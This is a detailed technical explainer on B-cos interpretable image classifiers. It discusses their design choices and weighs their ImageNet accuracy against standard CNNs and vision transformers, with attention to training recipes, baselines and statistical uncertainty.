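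To see how much the constants matter, Böhle and colleagues left them in small B-cos ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of normalisation, then measured how much they contributed to the score difference between the top two classes. With batch normalisation, the constants accounted for most of that difference, so a contribution map would have missed most of the reason for the network's choice. With layer normalisation, which uses the values of a single image, they did not seem decisive. With a third kind, which normalises each position separately, they favoured the second-placed class.

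B-cos CNNs therefore have no constants in any layer, a change that by itself affects accuracy. In normalisation layers, this always means removing β. Whether the mean is also a problem depends on where it comes from:

- If the layer computes the mean from the current image, it can stay. For the values 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, and the first output before scaling is 2 − 4 = −2. This equals ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 4 − ⅓ × 6, a weighted sum of the inputs, so the contributions are still complete.
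- Batch normalisation uses a stored average of the training data when it classifies a new image. That average is a constant, so Böhle and colleagues removed the subtraction too. For a new image, the layer then only multiplies each channel by a fixed number.

Normalisation also weakens the argument that training pushes the weights to align with the input. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) lists three requirements for each layer: its output is bounded, it reaches this bound only when weights and input align, and increasing its output increases the output of the whole network. Layer normalisation violates the third, because it scales a layer's outputs back up when poor alignment has made them small. The network can also raise its scores through the learnt factor γ without better alignment. For the newer models, the case for alignment therefore depends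 more on tests of the explanations than on the mathematical bound.

### Constants that the network learns by itself

Some networks without explicit constants learnt a substitute for them. In a B-cos ResNet-18, the contribution maps highlighted the edges of every image. All images have edges, so the network could use them to raise the scores of all classes. It then used the features of the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes.

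The contribution maps represented this correctly, but they showed mostly the image border instead of the object. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average map over all classes, the object appeared, which supported their account of what the network was doing.

Böhle and colleagues traced the behaviour to the loss function. Binary cross-entropy normally has a target of 0 for each wrong class, and a more negative score brings the probability closer to 0. This rewards the network for evidence against 999 classes as well as evidence for one. For ImageNet, they changed the target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/1,000. With the added constant of −6.9, a class reaches this probability when its score is zero, so the network gains nothing from negative scores. After this change, the maps focused on the objects.

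### Why images have six channels

B-cos networks use the same colour encoding as CoDA-Nets. Each pixel has the values (r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b), which lets dark pixels contribute to the score. The six values always add up to 3, so Böhle and colleagues describe dark and bright pixels as having the same amount of signal. But the length of the six-value vector, which limits the output of a B-cos unit, varies from 1.22 for a medium grey pixel to 1.73 for a black or white one.

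The six-channel encoding also allows the weights to be shown in colour. Alignment pressure affects the direction of the weights but not their length, so the direction alone has to identify the colour. With three channels, a nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) and a bright red one (1, 0, 0) point in the same direction, so they can't be told apart this way. With six channels, they become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which are about 48° apart.

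Böhle and colleagues turn a row of W(x) into a picture by scaling each pair of weights to add up to 1. If the weights for r and 1 − r are 0.1 and 0.3, they become 0.25 and 0.75, and the pixel gets a red value of 0.25. Pixels with longer weight vectors are more opaque. The picture includes only pixels that contribute positively to the class, while the contribution map also includes those that count against it.

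The first layer of a standard pretrained network expects three channels, so anyone converting such a network has to adapt it.

### How attention fits in

The attention layers of a vision transformer are already dynamic-linear. For an image whose patches form the matrix X, an attention layer computes

Attention(X) = A(X) V X.

The matrix V transforms the vector of each patch, and the attention matrix A(X) determines how much each patch contributes to the new vector of every other patch. To compute A(X), the layer compares the patches using two more matrices, Q ("query") and K ("key"), and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. For a given image, A(X)V is a single matrix that multiplies X.

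Suppose two patches have one value each, 2 and 6. V multiplies each value by 0.5, and the attention weights for the first patch are 0.25 and 0.75. The new value of the first patch is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.5, to which the two patches contribute 0.25 and 2.25. As with the scaling factors, the explanation takes the attention weights as given and does not show how Q and K produced them.

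A transformer also contains ordinary layers, which have to change. The group published two designs in 2023. The first, from *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, uses a B-cos CNN to turn the image into the vectors that the transformer processes. The second appears in the longer version of the B-cos work.

| Part of the transformer | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Q and K | Linear | Linear |
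| V | B-cos | Linear |
| Projection after attention | B-cos | B-cos |
| Fully connected layers and classifier | B-cos | B-cos |
| Normalisation | Only for computing A(X) | Bias-free |
| Position of each patch | Learnt factors that multiply A(X) | Learnt vectors added to the patches |

The first design follows the three requirements closely. It uses normalisation only to compute the attention matrix, because softmax is hard to train on inputs of unrestricted size. In the second design, Böhle and colleagues kept Q, K and V linear because this worked best in their experiments. They suggested that linear layers may suit softmax better.

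The two designs also differ in whether their explanations are complete. The second adds a position code E to the patches, as standard transformers do, so the network processes X + E. Its output is W(X + E) = WX + WE, where W is the effective matrix for that input. The contribution map shows WX but leaves out WE. In the small example, position codes of 1 and −1 would change the patch values to 3 and 5. If the attention weights stayed the same, the output would be 2.25, but the image's contributions would still add up to 2.5.

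Böhle and colleagues found that the position codes did not make the explanations harder to interpret, and they left a design without the codes to future work. Their first design had already avoided the problem, because its position factors only change the attention matrix and so become part of W(x). They had also argued that added codes suit B-cos units poorly, because a unit has to align with its whole input, including the code, and so may learn to recognise a pattern only in certain positions. In the first design, multiplying factors consistently gave higher accuracy than added codes.

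### From the 2022 design to the 2023–24 design

In the 2022 networks, two B-cos units replaced each unit of the original architecture, and only the larger of their outputs passed to the next layer. This operation, called MaxOut, keeps the network dynamic-linear because it selects one of two weight vectors for a given image. A large output still requires at least one of the two vectors to align with the input. Böhle and colleagues found networks with MaxOut much easier to train than those with ReLU, possibly because ReLU units can get stuck at zero and stop learning.

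| | 2022 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos units per original unit | Two | Usually one |
| Extra activation function | MaxOut | None in most models |
| Normalisation | None, with constants tuned for each architecture | Bias-free |
| Target for wrong classes on ImageNet | 0 | 1/1,000 |
| Probability of a class with score zero on ImageNet | 1% | 0.1% |
| Architectures | CNNs | CNNs and vision transformers |

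The second unit roughly doubles the number of parameters. The 2022 B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a CNN, has 15.8 million parameters, compared with 7.9 million for the standard network. Its accuracy therefore reflects a larger model as well as a different kind of unit. The newer B-cos CNNs drop the second unit and are about the same size as their baselines.

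## How accurate are B-cos CNNs next to ResNets and other standard CNNs?

After about 90 epochs of training on ImageNet (an epoch is one pass through the training set), B-cos CNNs are on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than standard CNNs of the same architecture. With a longer and more elaborate training recipe, they are 1.4 to 5.0 points less accurate. Even the largest loss is far smaller than BagNet's 13 to 20 points. But the B-cos and standard networks were rarely trained in the same way, so these differences do not measure the effect of the B-cos units alone.

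### The 2022 networks

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle and colleagues converted four standard architectures to B-cos versions and trained them from scratch. The four include DenseNet, which passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and Inception-v3, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel. For the standard versions, they used the accuracies published by torchvision, a library of image models with trained weights.

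| Network | Standard | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 p.p. |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 p.p. |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 p.p. |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 p.p. |
| DenseNet-121, longer B-cos training | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0.0 p.p. |

The conditions mostly favoured the B-cos networks. They had about twice as many parameters because of their doubled units, and they trained for 100 epochs with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. The standard torchvision recipe has 90 epochs and only crops and mirrors the images. On the other hand, the B-cos networks had to do without batch normalisation, and Böhle and colleagues used one simple recipe for all four.

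The only gain, for VGG-11, depends on the choice of baseline. Böhle and colleagues' 2023 paper compares a newer B-cos VGG-11 with a standard VGG-11 that reaches 70.4%, probably the version with batch normalisation. Against that baseline, the 2022 B-cos network would be 0.8 p.p. less accurate instead of 0.6 p.p. more accurate.

The last row of the table is the most unequal comparison. Böhle and colleagues trained this B-cos DenseNet-121 for 200 epochs, with smaller batches and a learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) that fell gradually instead of in one step. They did not give the standard network the same extra training.

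The supplement to the 2022 paper shows how much the doubled size contributed. A B-cos DenseNet-121 with single units, which is as large as the standard network, reached 72.6%, 1.8 p.p. below it. A narrower network with doubled units, also about that size, reached 73.2%, 1.2 p.p. below. The full-width version with doubled units reached 74.3%, a full point above its result after 100 epochs, so these runs apparently used the longer training too. If so, the B-cos DenseNet-121 needed both twice the training and twice the parameters to match its baseline.

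### Eleven networks under the 90-epoch recipe

The 2023–24 networks are a better test because they are about the same size as their baselines. Böhle and colleagues trained eleven of them with a recipe modelled on torchvision's. They include ResNeXt-50, a ResNet-50 variant that splits its filters into 32 parallel groups.

| Network | Standard | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4% | 69.0% | −1.4 p.p. |
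| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | −1.1 p.p. |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 72.1% | −1.2 p.p. |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 p.p. |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 76.3% | −1.1 p.p. |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 76.6% | −1.7 p.p. |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | −0.8 p.p. |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 p.p. |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.6% | 75.0% | −0.6 p.p. |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9% | 75.6% | −1.3 p.p. |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 75.6% | −2.0 p.p. |

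The mean accuracy loss is 1.1 p.p., or about 540 of the 50,000 validation images. The new design reduced the loss from 1.6 to 1.2 p.p. for ResNet-34 and from 1.1 to 0.8 p.p. for DenseNet-121, although its networks had only about half as many parameters as those from 2022.

ResNet-50 is the most familiar of these architectures, and its B-cos version lost only 0.2 p.p., the smallest loss in the table. That is a large improvement on the CoDA hybrids, which lost 1.4 to 4.7 p.p. against the same ResNet-50 and explained only its last layers, while the B-cos network explains its scores down to the pixels. But ResNet-50 is a poor guide to the other networks, since nine of the other ten lost about three times as much or more, and ResNeXt-50 lost ten times as much.

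B-cos ResNets also gain less from added depth. Going from 50 to 152 layers raises accuracy by 2.2 p.p. for the standard network but only 0.7 p.p. for the B-cos network. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, which uses parallel groups, raises the standard network's accuracy by 1.5 p.p. but lowers the B-cos network's by 0.3 p.p. The DenseNets show no clear trend with size.

*B-cos Networks v2*, the public collection of code and trained weights by Böhle, Singh and colleagues, lists accuracies that differ from those in the paper by up to 0.3 p.p. With these figures, the mean loss in accuracy is 1.0 p.p., and the B-cos ResNet-152 (76.48%) is slightly less accurate than the B-cos ResNet-101 (76.53%).

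### How equal were the 90-epoch comparisons?

The standard accuracies in the table again come from torchvision. Böhle and colleagues retrained standard networks only without bias terms. These networks help to show where the accuracy loss comes from, but they do not replace an ordinary baseline.

The B-cos and standard networks were both trained on random crops and mirrored images for 90 epochs, or 100 for ResNeXt-50, but with different optimizers and learning-rate schedules. The standard ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent, with the learning rate divided by 10 every 30 epochs. The B-cos networks used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their learning rate rose for five epochs and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

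In PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021), a similar rise and smooth fall in the learning rate, together with larger batches and a higher peak rate, raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 76.49%. Against this better-trained baseline, the B-cos ResNet-50 would lose 0.6 p.p. instead of 0.2.

The test images may also have differed. Böhle and colleagues write that they evaluated their networks on full images, scaled so that the shorter side had 256 pixels. The torchvision figure for ResNet-50 comes from images scaled the same way but then cropped to the central 224 × 224 pixels. PyTorch reports that standard networks trained on 224-pixel crops score noticeably better on larger test images. If B-cos networks do too, the full images gave them a small advantage, though nobody can tell its size from the published results.

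### The 600-epoch recipe

PyTorch published a stronger training recipe for standard networks in November 2021, and Böhle and colleagues adapted it for B-cos networks. It lasts 600 epochs and alters the training images so heavily that the same picture rarely appears twice. One method, MixUp, blends two images, and another, CutMix, pastes a piece of one image into another. The recipe also keeps a running average of the weights, which tends to be more accurate than the weights at any single step.

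Böhle and colleagues used it for two ResNets and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN with many features borrowed from vision transformers.

| Network | Standard | B-cos | Difference | Difference after 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 79.5% | −1.4 p.p. | −0.2 p.p. |
| ResNet-152 | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 p.p. | −1.7 p.p. |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 p.p. | |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 79.7% | −4.4 p.p. | |

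B-cos networks clearly benefit from better training. Both ResNets gained 3.6 p.p., and the ResNet-152 passed 80%, which Böhle and colleagues call unprecedented for a model with such detailed built-in explanations. (Their text puts the gain for ResNet-152 at 3.2 p.p., but their tables show a rise from 76.6% to 80.2%, and the accuracies of the released weights also differ by about 3.7 p.p.)

The standard ResNet-50 gained 4.7 p.p. and the standard ResNet-152 gained 4.0 p.p., both more than their B-cos versions, so the gap widened. It widened substantially for ResNet-50 but by only 0.4 p.p. for ResNet-152, which could be chance. This suggests, but only weakly, that better training increases the accuracy lost by using B-cos, since just two architectures were trained under both recipes.

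ConvNeXt is more accurate than ResNet as a standard network but less accurate as a B-cos network. The standard ConvNeXt-Tiny is 1.6 p.p. more accurate than the slightly smaller standard ResNet-50, but its B-cos version is 2.0 p.p. less accurate than the B-cos ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Base, with about 88 million parameters to ResNet-152's 60 million, is 1.8 p.p. more accurate than ResNet-152 as a standard network but 0.5 p.p. less accurate as a B-cos network. ResNeXt-50 had already lost its advantage over ResNet-50 under the 90-epoch recipe. Improvements that designers found by experimenting with standard networks evidently do not carry over automatically to B-cos networks.

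The released weights include networks that are not in the paper's tables. A B-cos DenseNet-121 trained with the long recipe reaches 77.3%, 3.7 p.p. more than after 90 epochs. PyTorch's article gives no accuracy for a standard DenseNet under this recipe, so the size of the loss is unclear. There are also two B-cos ConvNeXts with batch normalisation, which raises the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base to 80.1% but lowers that of ConvNeXt-Tiny to 76.8%. They remain 4.0 and 5.7 p.p. below the standard ConvNeXts.

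For someone choosing among architectures, the accuracy loss is larger than in most matched pairs. The most accurate B-cos CNN in the paper, the ResNet-152 with 80.2%, is 3.9 p.p. behind the standard ConvNeXt-Base. It is also 0.7 p.p. behind the standard ResNet-50, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Comparing across training recipes can be just as misleading in favor of B-cos. The B-cos ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs is 3.4 p.p. more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 trained for 90, but only because of its training recipe.

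### Could the recipe explain the ConvNeXt losses?

Böhle and colleagues attribute the ConvNeXt accuracy losses at least partly to the training protocol, which they argue had been "meticulously optimised" for standard ConvNeXts. They expect B-cos networks to improve significantly after a similar effort.

The recipe's history only partly supports this. The cited recipe is PyTorch's, which predates the ConvNeXt paper and was tuned on the standard ResNet-50. If it favored any network, it was that one, yet the B-cos ResNet-50 scored only 1.4 p.p. lower. PyTorch gained 0.53 p.p. by adjusting weight decay, which keeps weights small, but this could not have helped B-cos networks, because their units rescale their weights to length 1 anyway. The broader argument still holds, because nobody had tuned this recipe for B-cos ConvNeXts, while the published accuracies of the standard ConvNeXts may come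 from settings chosen for them.

There is good evidence that a poorly matched training recipe can lower accuracy this much. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) point out that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so even two networks trained identically may not compete on equal terms. They applied their own 600-epoch recipe, tuned on ResNet-50, to many other architectures without adapting it. EfficientNetV2-rw-M, a modern CNN, reached 80.6%, compared with 84.8% under its original recipe. This loss of 4.2 p.p., with no change to the network, is nearly as large as that of the B-cos ConvNeXts.

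Wightman and colleagues also tuned one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 reached 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6% with the ResNet recipe, compared with 79.2% and 80.4% with the transformer recipe. The choice of recipe changed the gap between the two models by 1.5 p.p., which is more than the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy loss.

The same design would test the reply. Researchers would tune one training recipe for the B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny and one for the standard version, with the same number of trial runs for each. They would choose the settings using images held back from the training set, not the validation set, and then train both networks under both recipes. If, with each network under its own recipe, the B-cos version came within 1 or 2 p.p. of the standard one, most of the present loss would be due to training. If it stayed 4 or 5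 p.p. behind, the loss would be due to the B-cos architecture itself.

A check that takes less compute, since it needs no tuning, is to train a standard ConvNeXt with exactly the same settings as the B-cos one, including Adam. This would show how much accuracy an ordinary network loses under these settings. Böhle and colleagues trained their own baselines for vision transformers, but used torchvision's figures for ConvNeXts.

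### How precisely are the gaps known?

An accuracy measured on 50,000 images is an estimate, because a different sample of images would give a slightly different result. For a network with an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000) = 0.0019,

or about 0.2 p.p. The true accuracy would lie within two standard errors, roughly 0.4 p.p. on either side, about 95% of the time.

If two networks were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be √2 times as large, or 0.27 p.p. But both networks classify the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both. Only the images that exactly one network gets right affect the difference. If there are 7,500 of these, 15% of the total, the standard error is about √7,500 ≈ 87 images, or 0.17 p.p.

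Training adds a second source of chance. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different networks. *ResNet strikes back* trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds. The accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 p.p. The run used for the paper's main results was 0.13 p.p. above the mean.

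*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) found nearly the same spread across 50 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10 p.p. and a range from 75.25% to 75.69%. Picard started every ImageNet run from the same pretrained weights, except for the last layer, and suspected that this understated the variation. The 100 runs from scratch suggest that it did not for ResNet-50. Picard also warns that researchers who try many variants and publish the best may select a lucky seed without noticing.

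A lucky seed seems to help only on a particular set of test images. *ResNet strikes back* reports a limited correlation between a run's accuracy on the usual validation set and its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images, and the best seed on one was not the best on the other. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a stronger result by Jordan (2023), who found that seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1%. A lead of 0.2 p.p. between two runs is therefore very weak evidence of which network would do better on new photographs.

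For two single runs, the seeds contribute a standard error of about 0.14 p.p. to the difference. Combined with the sampling error, this gives 0.2 to 0.3 p.p., so a gap needs to be around half a point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By this standard:

- The 0.2 p.p. loss of the B-cos ResNet-50 under the 90-epoch recipe is indistinguishable from zero.
- The losses of DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-169, 0.5 and 0.6 p.p., are borderline.
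- The other eight losses under that recipe, and all four under the 600-epoch recipe, are too large to be chance.

The B-cos network was less accurate than the standard network in all eleven 90-epoch comparisons. If the two types were equally accurate and chance alone decided each comparison, the probability of this would be 1 in 2,048. The comparisons share test images, so they are not fully independent, but an average loss of about 1 p.p. is hard to attribute to chance.

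These calculations use the spread between runs of standard ResNets, because Böhle and colleagues report no repeated runs of their ImageNet networks. The spread of B-cos networks is probably similar. *B-cosification* (2024), a paper on turning trained standard networks into B-cos networks, reports that accuracy varies by about 0.1 p.p. between runs of converted ResNet-50s. The same paper gives the accuracy of the B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch as 75.6% in one place and 75.9% in another. With the lower figure, its accuracy loss would be 0.5 p.p. instead of 0.2.

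Both sides also had small opportunities to pick a favourable result. PyTorch reports the best of three runs for its ResNet-50, which adds a little under 0.1 p.p. on average, given a standard deviation of 0.10 p.p. For networks with averaged weights, Böhle and colleagues tested both the averaged and the final weights and reported the better result. The differences in training matter much more. A better learning-rate schedule raised the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.36 p.p., and a change of recipe changed the accuracy difference with DeiT-S by 1.5 p.p. Running more seeds would reduce the random error but would not remove the differences between recipes.

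*B-cosification* shares authors with the original work, so its figures are not an independent replication. The weights and an evaluation script are public, so anyone with the ImageNet validation set can check the released networks' accuracy. Only new training runs would show whether those accuracies are typical, preferably runs by another group that also trains standard networks for comparison.

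## How accurate are B-cos vision transformers next to standard ones?

The smallest B-cos vision transformer is 10.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard transformer of the same design, while the largest B-cos transformers nearly match their standard counterparts. However, the standard transformers in this comparison barely improve as they grow, and other groups have trained standard transformers of similar size to be 4 to 7 points more accurate. The near match therefore may not mean that a large enough transformer can have a built-in explanation with almost no loss of accuracy.

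### Eight models trained for 90 epochs

Böhle and colleagues trained four sizes of transformer from scratch. All represent a 224 × 224 image as a 14 × 14 grid of vectors. The sizes differ mainly in vector length, which is 192 for Tiny, 384 for Small, 768 for Base and 1,024 for Large. The plain Tiny, Small and Base models have 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by fully connected layers.

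The "Large" model here has 14 blocks and 178 million parameters, compared with 24 blocks and about 300 million in the original ViT-Large. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this shortened version so that it would need about as much computation as a common size of CNN.

Each size has a plain version and a version with a convolutional stem, which is a few convolutional layers placed before the transformer blocks.

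| Model | Parameters | Standard | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6 million | 70.3% | 60.0% | −10.3 p.p. |
| Small | 22 million | 74.4% | 69.2% | −5.2 p.p. |
| Base | 87 million | 75.3% | 74.4% | −0.9 p.p. |
| Large | 179 million | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 p.p. |
| Tiny, with stem | 5 million | 72.6% | 67.3% | −5.3 p.p. |
| Small, with stem | 21 million | 75.7% | 74.5% | −1.2 p.p. |
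| Base, with stem | 81 million | 76.8% | 77.1% | +0.3 p.p. |
| Large, with stem | 167 million | 77.9% | 77.8% | −0.1 p.p. |

The accuracies that Böhle and colleagues list for the released weights are within 0.1 p.p. of these.

This comparison is better than the one for CNNs in one respect, because Böhle and colleagues trained the standard transformers themselves. Chance can explain differences of up to half a point, and the Base and Large models with a stem differ from their baselines by less than that. The small losses of the plain Base and Large models are probably real. The plain Tiny model classifies over 5,000 fewer validation images correctly than its baseline, the largest loss discussed so far for any B-cos network trained on ImageNet.

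Small B-cos transformers are also less accurate than B-cos CNNs. After 90 epochs, the B-cos ResNet-50 reaches 75.9% with 26 million parameters. The plain B-cos Small transformer is 6.7 points behind it, and the Small model with a stem is 1.4 points behind. The Large model with a stem is 1.9 points ahead but has more than six times as many parameters.

Some of the large models diverged, meaning their training loss rose sharply instead of falling. Böhle and colleagues lengthened the warm-up in response, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate gradually increases. Standard transformers are often unstable in training too. When Xiao and colleagues trained plain Base models with stochastic gradient descent and randomly chosen settings, most runs failed to converge. In their early trials of models twice as large as their shortened Large model, the training error sometimes spiked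 at random.

### What the convolutional stem does

A plain vision transformer multiplies all the pixel values in each 16 × 16 patch by a single matrix. This is the same as a convolution with very large filters that never overlap, which CNNs rarely use. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this step was why transformers are harder to train than CNNs.

Their stem replaces this step with a stack of 3 × 3 filters. In the version for the Small model, four layers each halve the width and height, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. A 1 × 1 convolution then produces vectors of the right length. The transformer blocks still receive a 14 × 14 grid, but each vector now depends on a region of 31 × 31 pixels that overlaps with neighbouring regions. The stem needs about as much computation as one transformer block, so Xiao and colleagues remove one block to keep the comparison fair.

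They tested the idea on standard Small models trained for 50 epochs. The plain model reached 72.3% and the one with the stem 76.0%. They also tried intermediate designs that kept one non-overlapping step but made it smaller:

| Size of the non-overlapping step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 × 16, applied directly to the image (plain model) | 72.3% |
| 16 × 16, after three convolutions | 73.8% |
| 8 × 8, after three convolutions | 74.9% |
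| 4 × 4, after three convolutions | 75.7% |
| 2 × 2, after three convolutions | 75.7% |
| None (convolutional stem) | 76.0% |

Accuracy falls as the step gets larger, which supports their explanation. The stem also contains batch normalisation and ReLU, but adding these to the plain model changed its accuracy by only about 0.1 p.p., so they are not the reason for the gain.

The stem helps B-cos transformers more than standard ones. It adds 7.3, 5.3, 2.7 and 2.7 points to the four B-cos models, from Tiny to Large, but only 2.3, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1 points to the standard models. The definition of a B-cos unit suggests why. Without the stem, a unit in the first layer has to align with a whole patch, which has 1,536 values across six colour channels. If an edge in the patch shifts by a few pixels, the cosine between the patch and the unit's weights falls, and with B = 2 the output falls with the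 square of the cosine. A 3 × 3 unit in the stem has only 54 input values, which can differ from its weights in far fewer ways. A large network has room for separate units for many versions of the same pattern, which may be why the stem helps the B-cos Tiny model most.

Böhle and colleagues found that the stem also improves the explanations. In a plain model, the effective weights for each patch are a mixture of the same 16 × 16 patterns (384 of them in the Small model). The mixtures in neighboring patches don't have to match, so the picture can break at the patch borders. With a stem, the regions overlap and the scaling factors of the small filters vary from position to position, so the weights can follow a contour across a border.

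### The 2023 preprint: a whole CNN in front

The first B-cos transformers had many more than four convolutional layers in front. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, from January 2023, Böhle and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 already trained to classify ImageNet, froze it, and trained transformers on its features.

This was the design with learnt position factors in the attention layers, and it also used MaxOut.

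Böhle and colleagues described the results as competitive with standard ViTs. Their preprint shows the accuracies only in plots, so its gaps cannot be compared with those in the table to a tenth of a point. The B-cos and standard transformers were also trained with different batch sizes, and the researchers advised caution in comparing them.

Batch size alone can affect accuracy a good deal. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) trained a standard Small transformer with batches of 1,024 and 4,096 images, keeping everything else the same. After 90 epochs, accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower with the larger batches.

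Because the preprint uses a frozen CNN, it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a B-cos transformer loses. A B-cos DenseNet-121 reaches about 74% by itself, so a transformer that starts from its features has less to learn, and there is less room for a constraint on the transformer to reduce accuracy. The eight later models avoid this problem because all their layers start from random weights.

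### Does the gap really shrink with size?

In the first table, the accuracy gap between plain B-cos and standard models falls from 10.3 to 0.7 points as the models grow. From Small to Large, the number of parameters grows eightfold, and the plain B-cos model gains 5.9 points while the standard one gains only 1.4.

The training recipe for all eight models comes from Beyer and colleagues, who developed it on the standard Small model. It alters the training images only lightly, with RandAugment and a small amount of MixUp. Beyer and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy after 90 epochs. The GitHub user sayakpaul closely reproduced this result in a separate run in *big_vision_experiments*, reaching 76.23%.

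Böhle and colleagues' standard Small model reached 74.4%, about 2 points less. Even their standard Large model, at 75.8%, is less accurate than the Small model that Beyer and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs. Small changes to the recipe can cause a shortfall of this size. Leaving out RandAugment and MixUp lowered Beyer and colleagues' result to 73.6%, and the larger batches lowered it to 74.7%.

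Training length matters too. With the original recipe, the standard Small model improved from 76.5% after 90 epochs to 78.5% after 150 and 80.0% after 300. Without RandAugment and MixUp, it stayed at 73.7% however long it trained. A model trained repeatedly on nearly the same images eventually fits them more closely without improving on new ones.

This overfitting seems to have affected the larger standard models, judging by their top-5 accuracy. For the plain standard models, it falls from 91.2% for Small to 91.0% for Base and 90.1% for Large, although top-1 accuracy rises slightly. For the plain B-cos models, top-5 accuracy rises with size, from 88.1% to 91.2% and 91.4%, which puts B-cos Large 1.3 points above its baseline.

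Xiao and colleagues provide a baseline with nearly the same training length. They trained standard models for 100 epochs, with stronger image augmentation (including CutMix) and a running average of the weights.

| Model | Standard, Böhle and colleagues (90 epochs) | Standard, Xiao and colleagues (100 epochs) | B-cos (90 epochs) | B-cos against Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3% | 66.8% | 60.0% | −6.8 p.p. |
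| Small | 74.4% | 76.7% | 69.2% | −7.5 p.p. |
| Base | 75.3% | 80.1% | 74.4% | −5.7 p.p. |
| Large | 75.8% | 80.1% | 75.1% | −5.0 p.p. |
| Tiny, with stem | 72.6% | 71.4% | 67.3% | −4.1 p.p. |
| Small, with stem | 75.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | −4.6 p.p. |
| Base, with stem | 76.8% | 81.6% | 77.1% | −4.5 p.p. |
| Large, with stem | 77.9% | 81.7% | 77.8% | −3.9 p.p. |

Against these baselines, the gap hardly shrinks. It stays between 3.9 and 4.6 points at every size for models with a stem, and falls only from 6.8 to 5.0 points for plain models.

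Böhle and colleagues' standard Tiny models are more accurate than Xiao and colleagues', perhaps partly because they are slightly larger, but all their other standard models are less accurate. Heavy changes to the training images tend to hold back a small model in a short run, while a large model needs them to avoid overfitting. With the lighter training recipe, the standard models are therefore hard for B-cos to match at Tiny and much easier to match at Base and Large.

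The pattern is the same with longer training. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) reports baseline accuracies of 72.7% for Tiny, 79.7% for Small, 82.2% for Base and 83.0% for the full-length Large, all for plain standard models trained on ImageNet alone for 300 epochs. Böhle and colleagues' standard models score 2.4, 5.3, 6.9 and 7.2 points lower, so the shortfall grows with model size as the reported accuracy loss from B-cos shrinks.

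The same comparison includes an older training recipe by Steiner and colleagues that reached 78.7% with Base but only 74.0% with Large. A larger transformer can be less accurate than a smaller one under an unsuitable recipe, so a baseline that doesn't improve with size doesn't show that the architecture has reached its limit.

Part of the limit is ImageNet itself. Even with Xiao and colleagues' recipe, the plain Large model is no more accurate than Base after 100 epochs, and after 400 it is slightly worse, at 81.8% against 82.1%. When they pretrained the models on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, Base rose to 83.6% and Large to 84.9%, but Small did not improve. The larger networks evidently needed more than the usual 1.3 million training images to use their extra capacity.

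### Do larger models absorb the constraint?

The accuracy loss could plausibly shrink as models grow, and the weak baselines don't rule this out. A B-cos unit responds to a narrower range of directions than an ordinary unit, so a network needs more of them to cover the same patterns. A Tiny model, with 192 numbers per patch, may have too few units, while a Large one has enough. The B-cos models do keep improving with size, and a network with too few units could not match even a weak baseline.

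The comparison with Xiao and colleagues is also unfair to B-cos, because only the standard models had the stronger recipe. The B-cos ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points from a better recipe, compared with 4.7 for the standard one. If B-cos transformers gained in the same proportion to standard ones, the plain Base model would rise from 74.4% to about 78%, and its gap would be about 2 points. With a stem, the gap would be just under 1 point. These are guesses from a single CNN, but they illustrate how far the true gap could be from both the 0.9 points in the original comparison and the 5.7 points against the stronger baseline.

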